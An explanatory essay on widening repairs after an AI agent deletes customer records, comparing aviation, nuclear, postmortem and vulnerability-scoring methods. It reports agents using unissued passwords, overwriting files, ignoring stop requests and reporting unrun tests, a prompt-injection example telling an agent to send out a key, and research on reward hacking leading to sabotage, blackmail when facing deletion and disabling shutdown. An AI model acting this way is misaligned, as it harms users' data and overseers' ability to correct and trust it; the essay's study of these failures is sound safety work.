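The third method comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which estimates the risk that a defect poses to a whole fleet. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. By early December, the FAA had estimated how many more fatal crashes would occur over the fleet's lifetime if nobody changed the software. Its analysts multiplied how often the fault would occur by the chance that it would cause a crash and by the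 amount of flying expected in that time. They got 15.4 crashes for a fleet that they expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people.

The estimate wasn't enough to decide whether to ground the fleet. Fifteen crashes over several decades is unacceptable, but only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service at the time. A rough calculation from the FAA's figures gives about a 1% chance of another crash in the 19 weeks between the two accidents. A defect that looks intolerable over a fleet's lifetime can therefore look tolerable over a few months, so a lab has to measure all its issues over the same period before comparing them.

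The second crash may have been bad luck, but the estimate of 15.4 crashes may also have been too low. It depended on the analysts' guess that only about one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. If they had guessed one in ten, the same multiplication would have given 154 crashes, and about a 10% chance of one in those 19 weeks.

### Scoring an AI near miss with the airline method

Airlines needed something faster for the thousands of safety reports they receive. A working group of airline safety specialists called ARMS published its Event Risk Classification in 2010. It asks what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how well the remaining barriers would have prevented that accident. The two answers lead to a number:

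| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. Events with the highest scores require immediate investigation, those with middle scores require a closer look, and those with the lowest scores only go into the airline's database.

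Another invented event at the lab involves issue 2, instructions hidden in web pages. The agent looks up an error message and opens a forum page with a hidden instruction to send a configuration file to an outside address. The file contains a key to the payment records of 40,000 customers. The agent tries to send the file, but the request fails because an engineer blocked that address two days earlier for an unrelated reason.

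1. **Adapt the rows.** Deaths and damaged aircraft are no use here, so the lab needs its own definitions, written before the event. Suppose its top row is permanent harm to more than 10,000 people.
2. **Choose the most credible accident.** An attacker could conceivably use the key to bankrupt the company, but it is much more likely that they would copy the payment records. Nobody can undo that, and it affects 40,000 people, so the event belongs in the top row.
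3. **List the remaining barriers.** The lab had trained the agent to ignore hidden instructions. That barrier failed, so it gets no credit. The blocklist worked, but it stops only addresses that someone has already added. An alarm would have reported the unusual download, but staff read those alarms the next morning. Together, these barriers are minimal.
4. **Read off the score.** The top row and the "minimal" column give 500, which calls for immediate investigation. A score based on the harm done would have been close to zero.
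5. **Check how firm the score is.** A rater who thinks the blocklist entry was pure luck would choose "not effective" and get 2,500. Another who trusts the blocklist more would choose "limited" and get 102.

The main weakness shows up in the last step, where reasonable people who disagree about one barrier can reach scores that differ by a factor of 25. Still, all three scores are far above what the lab would have given an event in which nothing was lost.

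A score of 500 rates a single incident, whereas equal-severity repair requires comparing issues. ARMS has a separate method for assessing issues, which also considers how often the triggering event happens. Suppose the agent meets ten pages with hidden instructions a year and obeys one in ten, and other safeguards miss one in ten of those attempts. The lab should expect 0.1 accidents a year, or an expected annual loss of $100,000 if each accident costs $1 million.

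In issue 4, the agent overwrites files without a backup 100 times a year. Somebody needs the old file one time in ten, and in a fifth of those cases nobody can rebuild it. That makes two losses a year, which at $50,000 each also total $100,000. The two issues are equally severe, although a typical overwritten file would get a much lower event score than the attempted leak. A lab that ranked issues by event score would wrongly leave issue 4 out of the repair.

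### Keeping the outcome out of the rating

The best protection against hindsight is a rating that staff wrote and dated before the incident. It should give the probability, the possible harm, the reasons for both and the version of the model it applies to. If staff correct it later, they should keep the old rating beside the correction and cite evidence that existed before the incident, so readers can see whether the new rating depends on anything learned from the incident.

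If there is no dated rating, the lab can get ratings from people who don't know which issue caused the incident. It would give them descriptions of all ten issues, written in the same style and with any mention of the incident removed. Finding such people is hard inside a small company, where everyone will quickly hear about the deleted records, but outside contractors or staff at another office might still be able to do the rating.

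The lab can also measure its own hindsight bias by copying Fischhoff's design. One group rates the ten issues without knowing the outcome, and another rates them knowing it. If the first group values issue 1 at $100,000 and the second at $200,000, and the two groups roughly agree on the other nine, hindsight probably added about $100,000. The lab should use the first group's figure.

Raters will disagree, and an average can hide the disagreement. Suppose three people value issue 6 at $40,000, $100,000 and $300,000. The average is about $147,000, which is above the $100,000 threshold set by issue 1. The median is exactly on the threshold, and the lowest rating is well below it. The lab should keep all three ratings and decide before any incident which statistic to compare with the threshold. Otherwise, someone who wants a smaller repair can pick the statistic that allows it.

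The rule also gives teams a reason to rate their own issues low, because a high rating can commit them to months of work after somebody else's failure. People who won't have to do the repairs should therefore give the ratings, or at least check them.

### Where the methods fail for AI

The nuclear and FAA methods need failure rates. Nuclear analysts have decades of records for pumps and valves, but a lab with a new agent has very little data. Even if the agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the lab can only be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. At 500 tasks a day, a rate just under that would still mean more than one failure a day on average.

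The test runs also have to resemble real work, and the results may not apply to the next model. A mechanical part stays much the same for years, while a lab may replace its agent's model every few months. A new model might stop overwriting files and become much better at getting around a blocklist. The rating for issue 4 would be too high and the rating for issue 2 too low, although both were reasonable when staff wrote them. Dated ratings protect against hindsight only if staff renew them whenever the model changes.

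The airline method has a similar problem with barriers. Unlike a stronger storm, a more capable agent can look for gaps in the safeguards around it, and it may well find one while trying to finish a task. Raters who call a barrier "effective" because it has always worked are relying on evidence about weaker models.

Equal-severity repair can tolerate some rating errors because it depends on comparisons between issues. If staff overestimate every issue tenfold, the same issues will still match or exceed issue 1. An error that affects only one issue is much more harmful, and hindsight produces this kind of error because only issue 1 has failed. Blind rating is therefore worthwhile even when nobody trusts the absolute numbers.

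Harms that have never happened are harder to rate. Airline staff can choose the "most credible accident" because they know how earlier flights ended. For issue 8, in which the agent takes another agent's message as approval, one rater might imagine a wasted afternoon and another might imagine hundreds of agents approving each other's mistakes across the company. Neither has past cases to check against. Scores for software vulnerabilities don't resolve this disagreement, because they rate flaws in code rather than an agent's behavior.

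When the nuclear regulator can't quantify a finding reliably, its staff use written criteria, such as how many safeguards remained and how long the problem lasted, and explain their judgment. A lab could do the same for issue 8. It could also score the issue twice, once for the most credible accident and once for the worst reasonable one. If issue 8 matches issue 1 on both scores, the repair should include it. If it matches only on the second, the lab has to decide how much weight to give an accident that nobody has seen, and should do so before the next incident.

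## Extending a fix from the cause to similar problems

Similar-cause repair avoids most of these rating problems. The lab only needs to know whether issue 6 has the same cause as issue 1, not how serious it looked before the incident. But the lab then has to explain why the agent deleted the records, and people who investigate failures disagree about whether such a question has one answer.

### From an outage to a list of repairs

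At Google, the data loss in the lab's incident would be enough to trigger a postmortem. Google also writes one when an outage takes too long to resolve or when the on-call engineer has to step in, for example by undoing a release. Anyone with a stake in the service can ask for one too.

Google wants these reviews to be blameless because people who fear punishment hide problems. Reviewers are meant to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew. Blame can also lead a lab to fix less. If the lab blames the engineer who left the password in an old file, it will probably only send that engineer on a course. By asking why the file still existed and why the agent could read it, the lab will find at least two fixes that also protect it when another engineer forgets a file.

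The review produces action items, each a specific piece of work with an owner. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how Google plans them. Some items are for investigating the incident, stopping it or repairing the damage. Others are for detecting future incidents sooner, making them less harmful or preventing them. Staff give each item a priority from P0 to P3, based on the risk that the incident will recur if nobody does the work. Any outage that users noticed must lead to at least one P0 or P1 item.

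Ranking this way keeps the plan focused on the incident. At the lab, teaching the agent to make backups (issue 4) might get a fairly high priority, since a backup would have made the deletion less harmful. The tests that never ran (issue 5) would get a P3 at best, regardless of how severe staff had rated the issue.

Lunney and colleagues warn against making the plan too narrow. A team that looks at one incident in isolation may "overfit" its solution, so they recommend reading the postmortems of similar incidents to find repairs that would help with several. They also warn that an alarm designed around exactly what happened helps only if the incident happens again in exactly the same way. The lab would do better to put an alarm on any login by the agent with a password that nobody issued to it than on the old configuration file.

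A broad plan may also never be carried out. Lunney and colleagues found that the most common shortcoming in Google's postmortems was a lack of follow-up. Engineers closed high-priority items faster on average, but the P1 items still open were almost as old as the open, lower-priority P3 items.

### Whether an incident has one cause

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, thought that looking for the root cause of an accident was a mistake. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argues that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have many layers of defence, so an accident happens only when several small faults coincide. Hochstein says the same of software outages. John Allspaw applied Cook's argument to web engineering in Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), and suggested that teams oversimplify because they are uncomfortable talking about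 mistakes and want to get the investigation over with.

The lab's incident fits Cook's description. It took a password in a readable file, an agent willing to use it, a database job that had got stuck and a night when nobody was watching. Several of the contributing causes also lie behind other issues on the tracker:

| What contributed to the deletion | Other issues with the same cause |
|---|---|
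| The agent treats any access it can get as permitted | 6 (open browser sessions) and 8 (another agent's approval) |
| The agent puts finishing the job ahead of stopping | 3 (working on after a user presses stop) |
| The agent changes data without saving a copy | 4 (overwriting files) |
| Nobody watches the agent overnight | 10 (no monitor) |

If the lab names only the agent's attitude to access as the root cause, it repairs three issues. If it names all four contributing causes, it repairs six. Either would count as similar-cause repair, so a manager who wants less work could name fewer causes. To prevent this, the lab should list the contributing causes before anyone estimates how much work the repairs would take.

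Cook goes further and claims that narrow remedies do little good. He argues that an identical accident was already very unlikely because the mix of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing, and that every new safeguard makes the system more complicated. He offers no figures, and the repeated incidents at the Microsoft email service suggest that his claim is too strong for software. A program or AI agent that does the same thing thousands of times a day can easily fail the same way twice.

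A major outage can occur without a single component failing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces its chapter on what to do in such cases with a day in 2019 when people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. Engineers then have no faulty part to look for elsewhere, so they have to study how the working parts affect each other.

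In a survey by J. Paul Reed, reported in *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, 91% of respondents considered recording fixes the core purpose of their postmortems. Reed then spent three months observing 12 engineers from the development, operations and security teams of one company. They used postmortems for much more than fixes, above all to correct their understanding of how their systems and teams fitted together.

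In one case, a security engineer had switched off some options in a networking library that the whole company used. Days later, another team caused an outage when it released a new version of its service. The review showed that the security team had no record of who was using which version of the library. The company started tracking versions, and the security team began contacting teams that were still on old ones. These changes addressed a gap that could have caused many other outages.

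Reed also found that teams at this company could choose to put up with a series of small outages rather than make a repair. That may be sensible when a team can restore the service in minutes, but it is a poor model for an agent that can delete customer records. Reed chose the company because it performed well, so we can't tell from the study whether this freedom caused the good performance.

### Extent of condition and extent of cause

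The nuclear industry widens repairs in a more orderly way. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a problem at a plant a white rating or worse, it expects the plant's operator to find out how far both the problem and its root cause extend. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) defines *extent of condition* as the extent to which the same fault exists in other equipment, processes or people's work. *Extent of cause* is the potential for the root cause to exist elsewhere, where it may have produced different faults. The NRC added the second term to its inspection procedures in 2003. Its *Change Notice 03-016* (2003) explained that staff might previously have spoken of "generic implications".

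The NRC's current instructions to inspectors, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), give the example of a misaligned safety injection system, which sends cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. A search for the extent of condition would look for other misaligned systems. In the search for the extent of cause, the fire protection staff realise that their fire suppression systems rely on the same method of tagging and alignment. The plant is then advised to change the fire suppression procedure and train all the fire protection staff.

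The lab could follow the same steps:

1. Describe the fault exactly: the agent logged in with a password that nobody had given it.
2. Look for the same fault elsewhere. Staff search for other passwords in readable files and check the logs of every other agent that runs on the same model. They can start on the day of the incident, because they don't yet need to know why the agent did it.
3. Find the root causes. By the NRC's criteria, the problem would not have happened without the root cause, correcting the cause will prevent this problem and similar ones, and the operator can realistically correct it.
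4. Ask where else each root cause could do harm. This is how the lab gets from passwords to browser sessions and approvals from other agents.
5. Choose a repair for each root cause, and decide how to measure whether it worked.

The lab is most likely to go wrong when finding the root cause, and the NRC lists several common errors that apply surprisingly well to AI. "The agent misused a password" only renames the event. "The agent is badly aligned" names a whole category of causes. "The agent broke the access policy" reports a violation without explaining why it happened and, like the other two, doesn't help staff decide where to look next.

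The NRC also wants operators to review earlier problems of the same kind. An operator that responded to a similar failure in the past only by training the individuals involved has to explain why that didn't work. After a single white finding, inspectors mainly challenge the operator's own analysis. When a plant's performance has declined further, inspectors assess the extent of condition themselves.

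Guidance from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, warns against the "checklist mentality" of doing all this once, in order, and then stopping. Investigators sometimes see the need for a wider search only after they have begun to analyse the causes, or even begun the repairs.

### The repair of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how far these searches can go. After the two crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The agency's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists seven safety issues and the fixes for each.

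Several repairs addressed the cause directly. MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down, had relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It now compares two sensors and doesn't use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can also act only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail, so far that pilots can't compensate with the control column.

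Boeing also repaired an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. Boeing had meant it to work on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge.

Boeing also fixed a fault that had played no part in either crash. While reviewing the safety analysis of MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely failure inside the flight control computer that could also make the stabilizer move by itself. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* states that this had never happened in 200 million hours of 737 flight. Safety again depended on the weak assumption behind the original design, that pilots would react in time. Boeing added a monitor that lets each of the aircraft's two flight control computers check the other's commands and shut them down if they are wrong. In the NRC's terms, this repair came from looking at the extent of cause.

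The wiring is harder to classify. The FAA re-examined the whole system that controls the stabilizer and found some wires so close together that a short circuit could create a hazard. Boeing had to reroute them in 12 areas of the aircraft, although they had not contributed to the crashes. The FAA's stated reason was that a changed design must comply with its regulations, and this wiring broke a 2007 rule on separation. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA order that made the repairs compulsory, names the single bad sensor reading as the unsafe condition but also requires the wiring change.

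AVweb's *FAA, EASA Argue Over MAX Wiring Issue* reported that the European regulator, EASA, wanted the wiring fixed before the aircraft flew again, while Boeing and the FAA thought it less urgent and were open to fixing aircraft already in service at a later scheduled maintenance visit. By March 2020 the FAA had rejected Boeing's initial proposal, and according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2020), Boeing planned to separate the wires before the aircraft returned to service.

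Boeing also changed some of the autopilot's behaviour at low speed, which the FAA describes as unrelated to the accidents. Boeing was replacing the software anyway, so this was presumably a convenient time to make these changes. A lab that has to retrain its agent after an incident could reasonably also fix unrelated issues that need only a little extra training data.

The wider repair had drawbacks. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. During a test flight of the new software, a warning light came on when it shouldn't have, because the two computers were working from slightly different data. Boeing had to revise the software again. Cook warns about this kind of side effect, although here the testers caught it before any passengers flew with the new software.

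After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA examined one control system very thoroughly and required Boeing to fix the problems it found there, including some that hadn't caused the crashes. This is a weak precedent for fixing every equally serious problem, because the FAA doesn't describe any attempt to rank all the aircraft's weaknesses and fix those that were as dangerous as MCAS. An equally dangerous weakness in the brakes, for example, would have fallen outside the search. The FAA also left problems outside the aircraft's design, such as airlines' maintenance practices, to other organisations.

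### How often narrow patches leave a way back in

Computer security has some of the best evidence that narrow fixes fail. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker released a fix. In *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), Maddie Stone of Project Zero found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone thought more thorough investigation and patching might have prevented those six.

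Later counts were higher. Stone judged at least nine of the 18 zero-days that Project Zero had recorded by mid-June 2022 to be variants of already patched flaws. Stone's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported that 17 of 41 zero-days were variants for the whole of 2022, or about 41%.

The definitions changed slightly between counts, so the rise from 25% to 41% may not be a real trend. A lab also can't use these percentages to work out how often narrow fixes fail, because they measure the share of exploited flaws that resembled an earlier one, without counting the patches that held. Software makers patch thousands of flaws a year, so most narrow patches could have worked well enough despite the 17 variants.

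Attackers also have a reason to look near an old flaw, because a patch shows them where the weakness was. With ordinary bugs, nobody is searching for others nearby. An AI agent is somewhere in between. It doesn't study old patches, but when the lab blocks one route to finishing a job, the most similar route is often the easiest one left.

### Repairs to a trained model

The agent's habit of using stray passwords isn't in any one place that staff can inspect, as engineers can inspect a valve or a line of code. Every copy of the model has the habit, so the extent of condition is in a sense easy to establish, but the lab still has to find out when the habit appears.

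It also has several kinds of repair to choose from, and they differ a lot in how much they cover:

- An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never use a password you were not given", takes minutes to write, but the agent may not follow it.
- A filter that blocks logins with unissued passwords works whatever the agent's reasons are, but it does nothing about open browser sessions.
- A change to the training environment, meaning the practice tasks and the way they are scored, can stop the lab from rewarding the behaviour in future models.
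- Retraining the current model can change its behaviour across many tasks at once, including some that the lab didn't intend to change.

Researchers have had some success building filters for a whole class of problems from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. They had a language model write many variations on attacks already observed, then trained a filter on the results. After seeing only one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240. It also protected against attacks that differed more from the ones it had seen, but less strongly, cutting their success rate by a factor of more than 15.

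Later defences start from the whole class of problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote rules about what content is allowed, had a model generate examples of both allowed and disallowed content, and trained filters on them. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the preceding conversation, because the earlier filters could miss harm that was visible only in context. It also screens most traffic first with a check that needs much less computing.

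These filters protect a model from people who want to misuse it, whereas the lab's agent caused the damage on its own. The lab could still use the same method. Staff could describe the general situation, in which the agent finds access that nobody meant to give it, and have a model write several hundred versions with passwords, open sessions, shared links and messages from other agents. They could use some for training and keep the rest to test whether the fix also works in situations the agent hasn't seen.

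### When one kind of cheating spreads

A model's training can connect problems that look unrelated. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a program's tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to them.

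The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it started to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A lab that had tested its fix only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

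A different repair worked much better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They think the model no longer learned to connect cheating with being the kind of model that does forbidden things. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about the tricks, the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

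If something like this happened at the lab, more problems would count as similar. Issue 5, in which the agent reports tests it never ran, doesn't involve passwords or permissions. But that habit and the one behind the incident could both come from training tasks that rewarded the agent for appearing to finish a job, by whatever means. An engineer who compared only the surface details of the two incidents would miss this connection. To check for it, the lab could correct the scoring of those tasks, retrain a copy of the model and see whether both habits become rarer. That test would be much more expensive than searching for other files that contain passwords.

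### Finding out why a model did it

Extending a fix to similar problems depends on knowing why the agent acted as it did. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains how much the reason can affect the repair. Suppose a company catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model mistakenly thought it was making a program faster, a simple filter that asks a user to approve destructive actions should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

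The post calls this kind of investigation *model forensics*. It counts a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. It then describes ten cases of alarming behaviour for which investigators found a less alarming explanation. In one, models solving maths problems kept disabling a mechanism that would have shut them down. They turned out to be confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and they stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions made clear which came first.

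In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of trials when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to think about what its situation meant for its goals.

Ten cases chosen to make a point can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. A less alarming explanation also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller repair. Anthropic concluded that one of its models had taken reckless actions because it was too eager to complete users' tasks. An agent that eager could delete a database without any ill will, and its eagerness would affect nearly everything it did.

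Investigators have three main tools. They can read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They can rerun the model many times from different points to see which parts of the situation matter most. They can also change one detail at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. The post applies these tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that had to add an automatic check to a programming project and save its work. The check found many old errors, which blocked the model from saving. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the block instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions.

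The researchers tested whether the model was avoiding the work. It took the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as they would expect if it was. They also considered whether the model had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone. When they described the situation as somebody else's and asked for advice, it never recommended leaving them alone.

They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, to look for signs that it was hiding what it had done. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the workaround. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They admit this could be wrong, since the model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

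The lab could similarly replay its agent's database job with a note beside the password saying that it belongs to a named administrator and nobody else may use it. If the agent then stops and asks for help, it probably misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and clearer instructions may also help with issues 6 and 8. If it uses the password anyway, the lab has a deeper problem. Staff could then vary the deadline, the difficulty of the job and the amount of supervision to find out when the agent does this. In the same post, the researchers mention that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions barely reduced the cheating, but most of it disappeared when the model played against a human.

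The lab can run these tests only if it can recreate the incident. That requires the full record of the agent's messages and a copy of the files as they were that night, and even then the lab may not be able to reproduce how an outside service responded. Explanations can also go out of date, as ratings do. Vanessa Huerta Granda, an engineering manager at Enova, raises this problem in the summary of the QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026). By the time a team has understood an incident and acted on it, the model may have been updated and the agent may have new tools and permissions.

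### Serious issues with unrelated causes

Suppose the lab follows every contributing cause, repairs issues 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and traces issue 5 back to the same training tasks. It still hasn't touched issue 2 (instructions hidden in web pages), issue 7 (internal documents sent to outside services) or issue 9 (software packages of unknown origin). Each of these costs $100,000 a year on average, so the lab would still lose $300,000 a year, compared with $700,000 if it had stopped at issues 1, 6 and 8.

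Investigating the incident more closely won't help with this, because it would only show more clearly that issue 9 had nothing to do with the deletion.

A lab that searches by cause can reach the remaining issues in one way, by asking why issue 1 was still open. The NRC wants operators to explain why they didn't catch a problem before it became serious, and one possible reason it gives is that they didn't finish repairing a problem they already knew about. The lab's staff knew about issue 1, rated it serious and left it open. That decision meets the NRC's criteria for a root cause, since the agent would not have deleted the records if the lab had fixed issue 1 in time, and the lab can change how long it tolerates serious issues. The same decision left issues 2, 7 and 9 open, so a lab that traces the cause back that far will have the same list of issues to fix as under equal-severity repair.

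## Reasons to fix less than everything of equal severity

The lab in the example could plausibly fix all ten of its serious issues, but companies that run ordinary software often have thousands. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open security flaws in a month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%.

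A company in that position has to leave most serious flaws open for a while, so it needs a way other than severity to choose which to fix first. Security researchers have studied this choice closely and can check afterwards which flaws attackers used. Their results are the best evidence against fixing every flaw of equal severity.

### Severity scores and attack forecasts

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known flaws. Most have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without a password or help from a user, and if a successful attack would expose data, alter it or shut the system down. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and the top of that range as critical.

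The CVSS base score, the part nearly everyone uses, doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Its specification states that it doesn't measure overall risk, but Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* that organisations used it to measure risk anyway. For example, the payment card industry required companies that store or process card data to fix every flaw with a score above 4.

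EPSS supplies the missing probability. The first version drew on 25,159 flaws published between 2016 and 2018. Attackers had exploited 3.7% of them within a year. The share was 37.1% for flaws that someone had already built into a ready-made attack tool, 21.2% for flaws in Microsoft products and 0.8% for flaws in Apple products. The first version used 16 facts of this kind about each flaw. The third uses 1,477 and forecasts each day how likely it is that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

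To test the third version, Jacobs and colleagues took data on about 192,000 published flaws as they stood on 1 December 2022 and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. They compared several rules for choosing what to fix, including fixing the flaws on the US government's KEV list, which records flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes spent on exploited flaws |
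|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | roughly 5% |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | roughly 45% |
| CVSS 9.1 or more | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, same number of fixes | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| KEV list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A company that fixed every flaw with a high or critical score would have caught most of the attacks, but about 19 in 20 of its fixes would have gone to flaws that nobody attacked that month. With EPSS, it could have caught as many with about an eighth of the work. Both figures are rough calculations from the paper's other numbers.

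The KEV list covered surprisingly few of the recorded attacks, partly because the government adds a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of an attack and a clear fix exists, while the researchers counted every recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. The researchers' sensors also detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, mostly ones that arrive over a network. Quiet attacks on a single company, which may well do the most harm, are probably missing from the data.

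This is strong evidence against fixing everything with the same CVSS score. It is weaker evidence against equal-severity repair, because ex ante severity includes likelihood and CVSS does not. NASA's list of critical items also left out likelihood. EPSS estimates likelihood, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it doesn't estimate the harm an attack would do or the effect of a company's own safeguards. A company could approximate ex ante severity by multiplying the EPSS probability by the damage it would suffer. It could then carry out an equal-severity repair by fixing everything above a threshold, and still leave most "critical" flaws alone.

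### Three federal rules in seven years

US policy went through a similar change. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies. Its *BOD 19-02*, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw on any system reachable from the internet, and 30 days to fix a high-severity one. These deadlines applied whether or not anyone had ever exploited the flaw.

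In November 2021 CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks to fix each new flaw on the list and six months to fix older ones. CISA argued that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, and that many "critical" flaws were so complex that nobody had seen an attack on them. Attackers also combined several flaws with lower scores to get into a system. The new order changed which flaws agencies fixed first, but they still had to meet the 2019 deadlines for the others.

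CISA (2026) announced a third order, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. Executive Gov reported that it revoked both earlier ones. The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security tools, an agency must fix a flaw within three days if it is on the KEV list and gives an attacker total control. The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Other combinations of answers get three, 14 or 60 days, and if all the answers are favourable, the agency can wait until it next upgrades the system. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA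 tried the rule on one large agency's flaws and found that 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait.

Supporters of a narrow repair could cite CISA's 2021 order, which put flaws that had already caused trouble ahead of flaws that only looked dangerous. The 2026 order supports them less, because it requires a fix within three days even for a flaw nobody has attacked, if outsiders can reach it, automate the attack and take total control. CISA first ranked flaws by potential harm, then put past attacks first, and now uses a rough mixture of likelihood and harm. The current rule is closer than either earlier one to judging flaws by how serious they looked beforehand, although most of the list can still wait.

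It is too early to know whether agencies can meet the new deadlines. They had 180 days to comply, until early December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set 7 December for its own matching rules. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, doubted in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

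The order also concentrates on systems that outsiders can reach. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* reports CISA's explanation that intruders already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and badly chosen settings, which patches don't fix. The lab's agent deleted the records the same way.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

The case for fixing less became more pressing in 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks people using AI found most of the 2026 flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) draws the usual conclusion that, besides severity scores, security teams need to know which flaws attackers use, which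 systems are exposed and what an attack would cost the business.

When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, the number exploited also doubles, to about 1,400 instead of about 670. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) is consistent with this, reporting that exploitation had grown by almost 100% according to Google. Defenders can ignore more flaws than before, but they also have more flaws to fix urgently.

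Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

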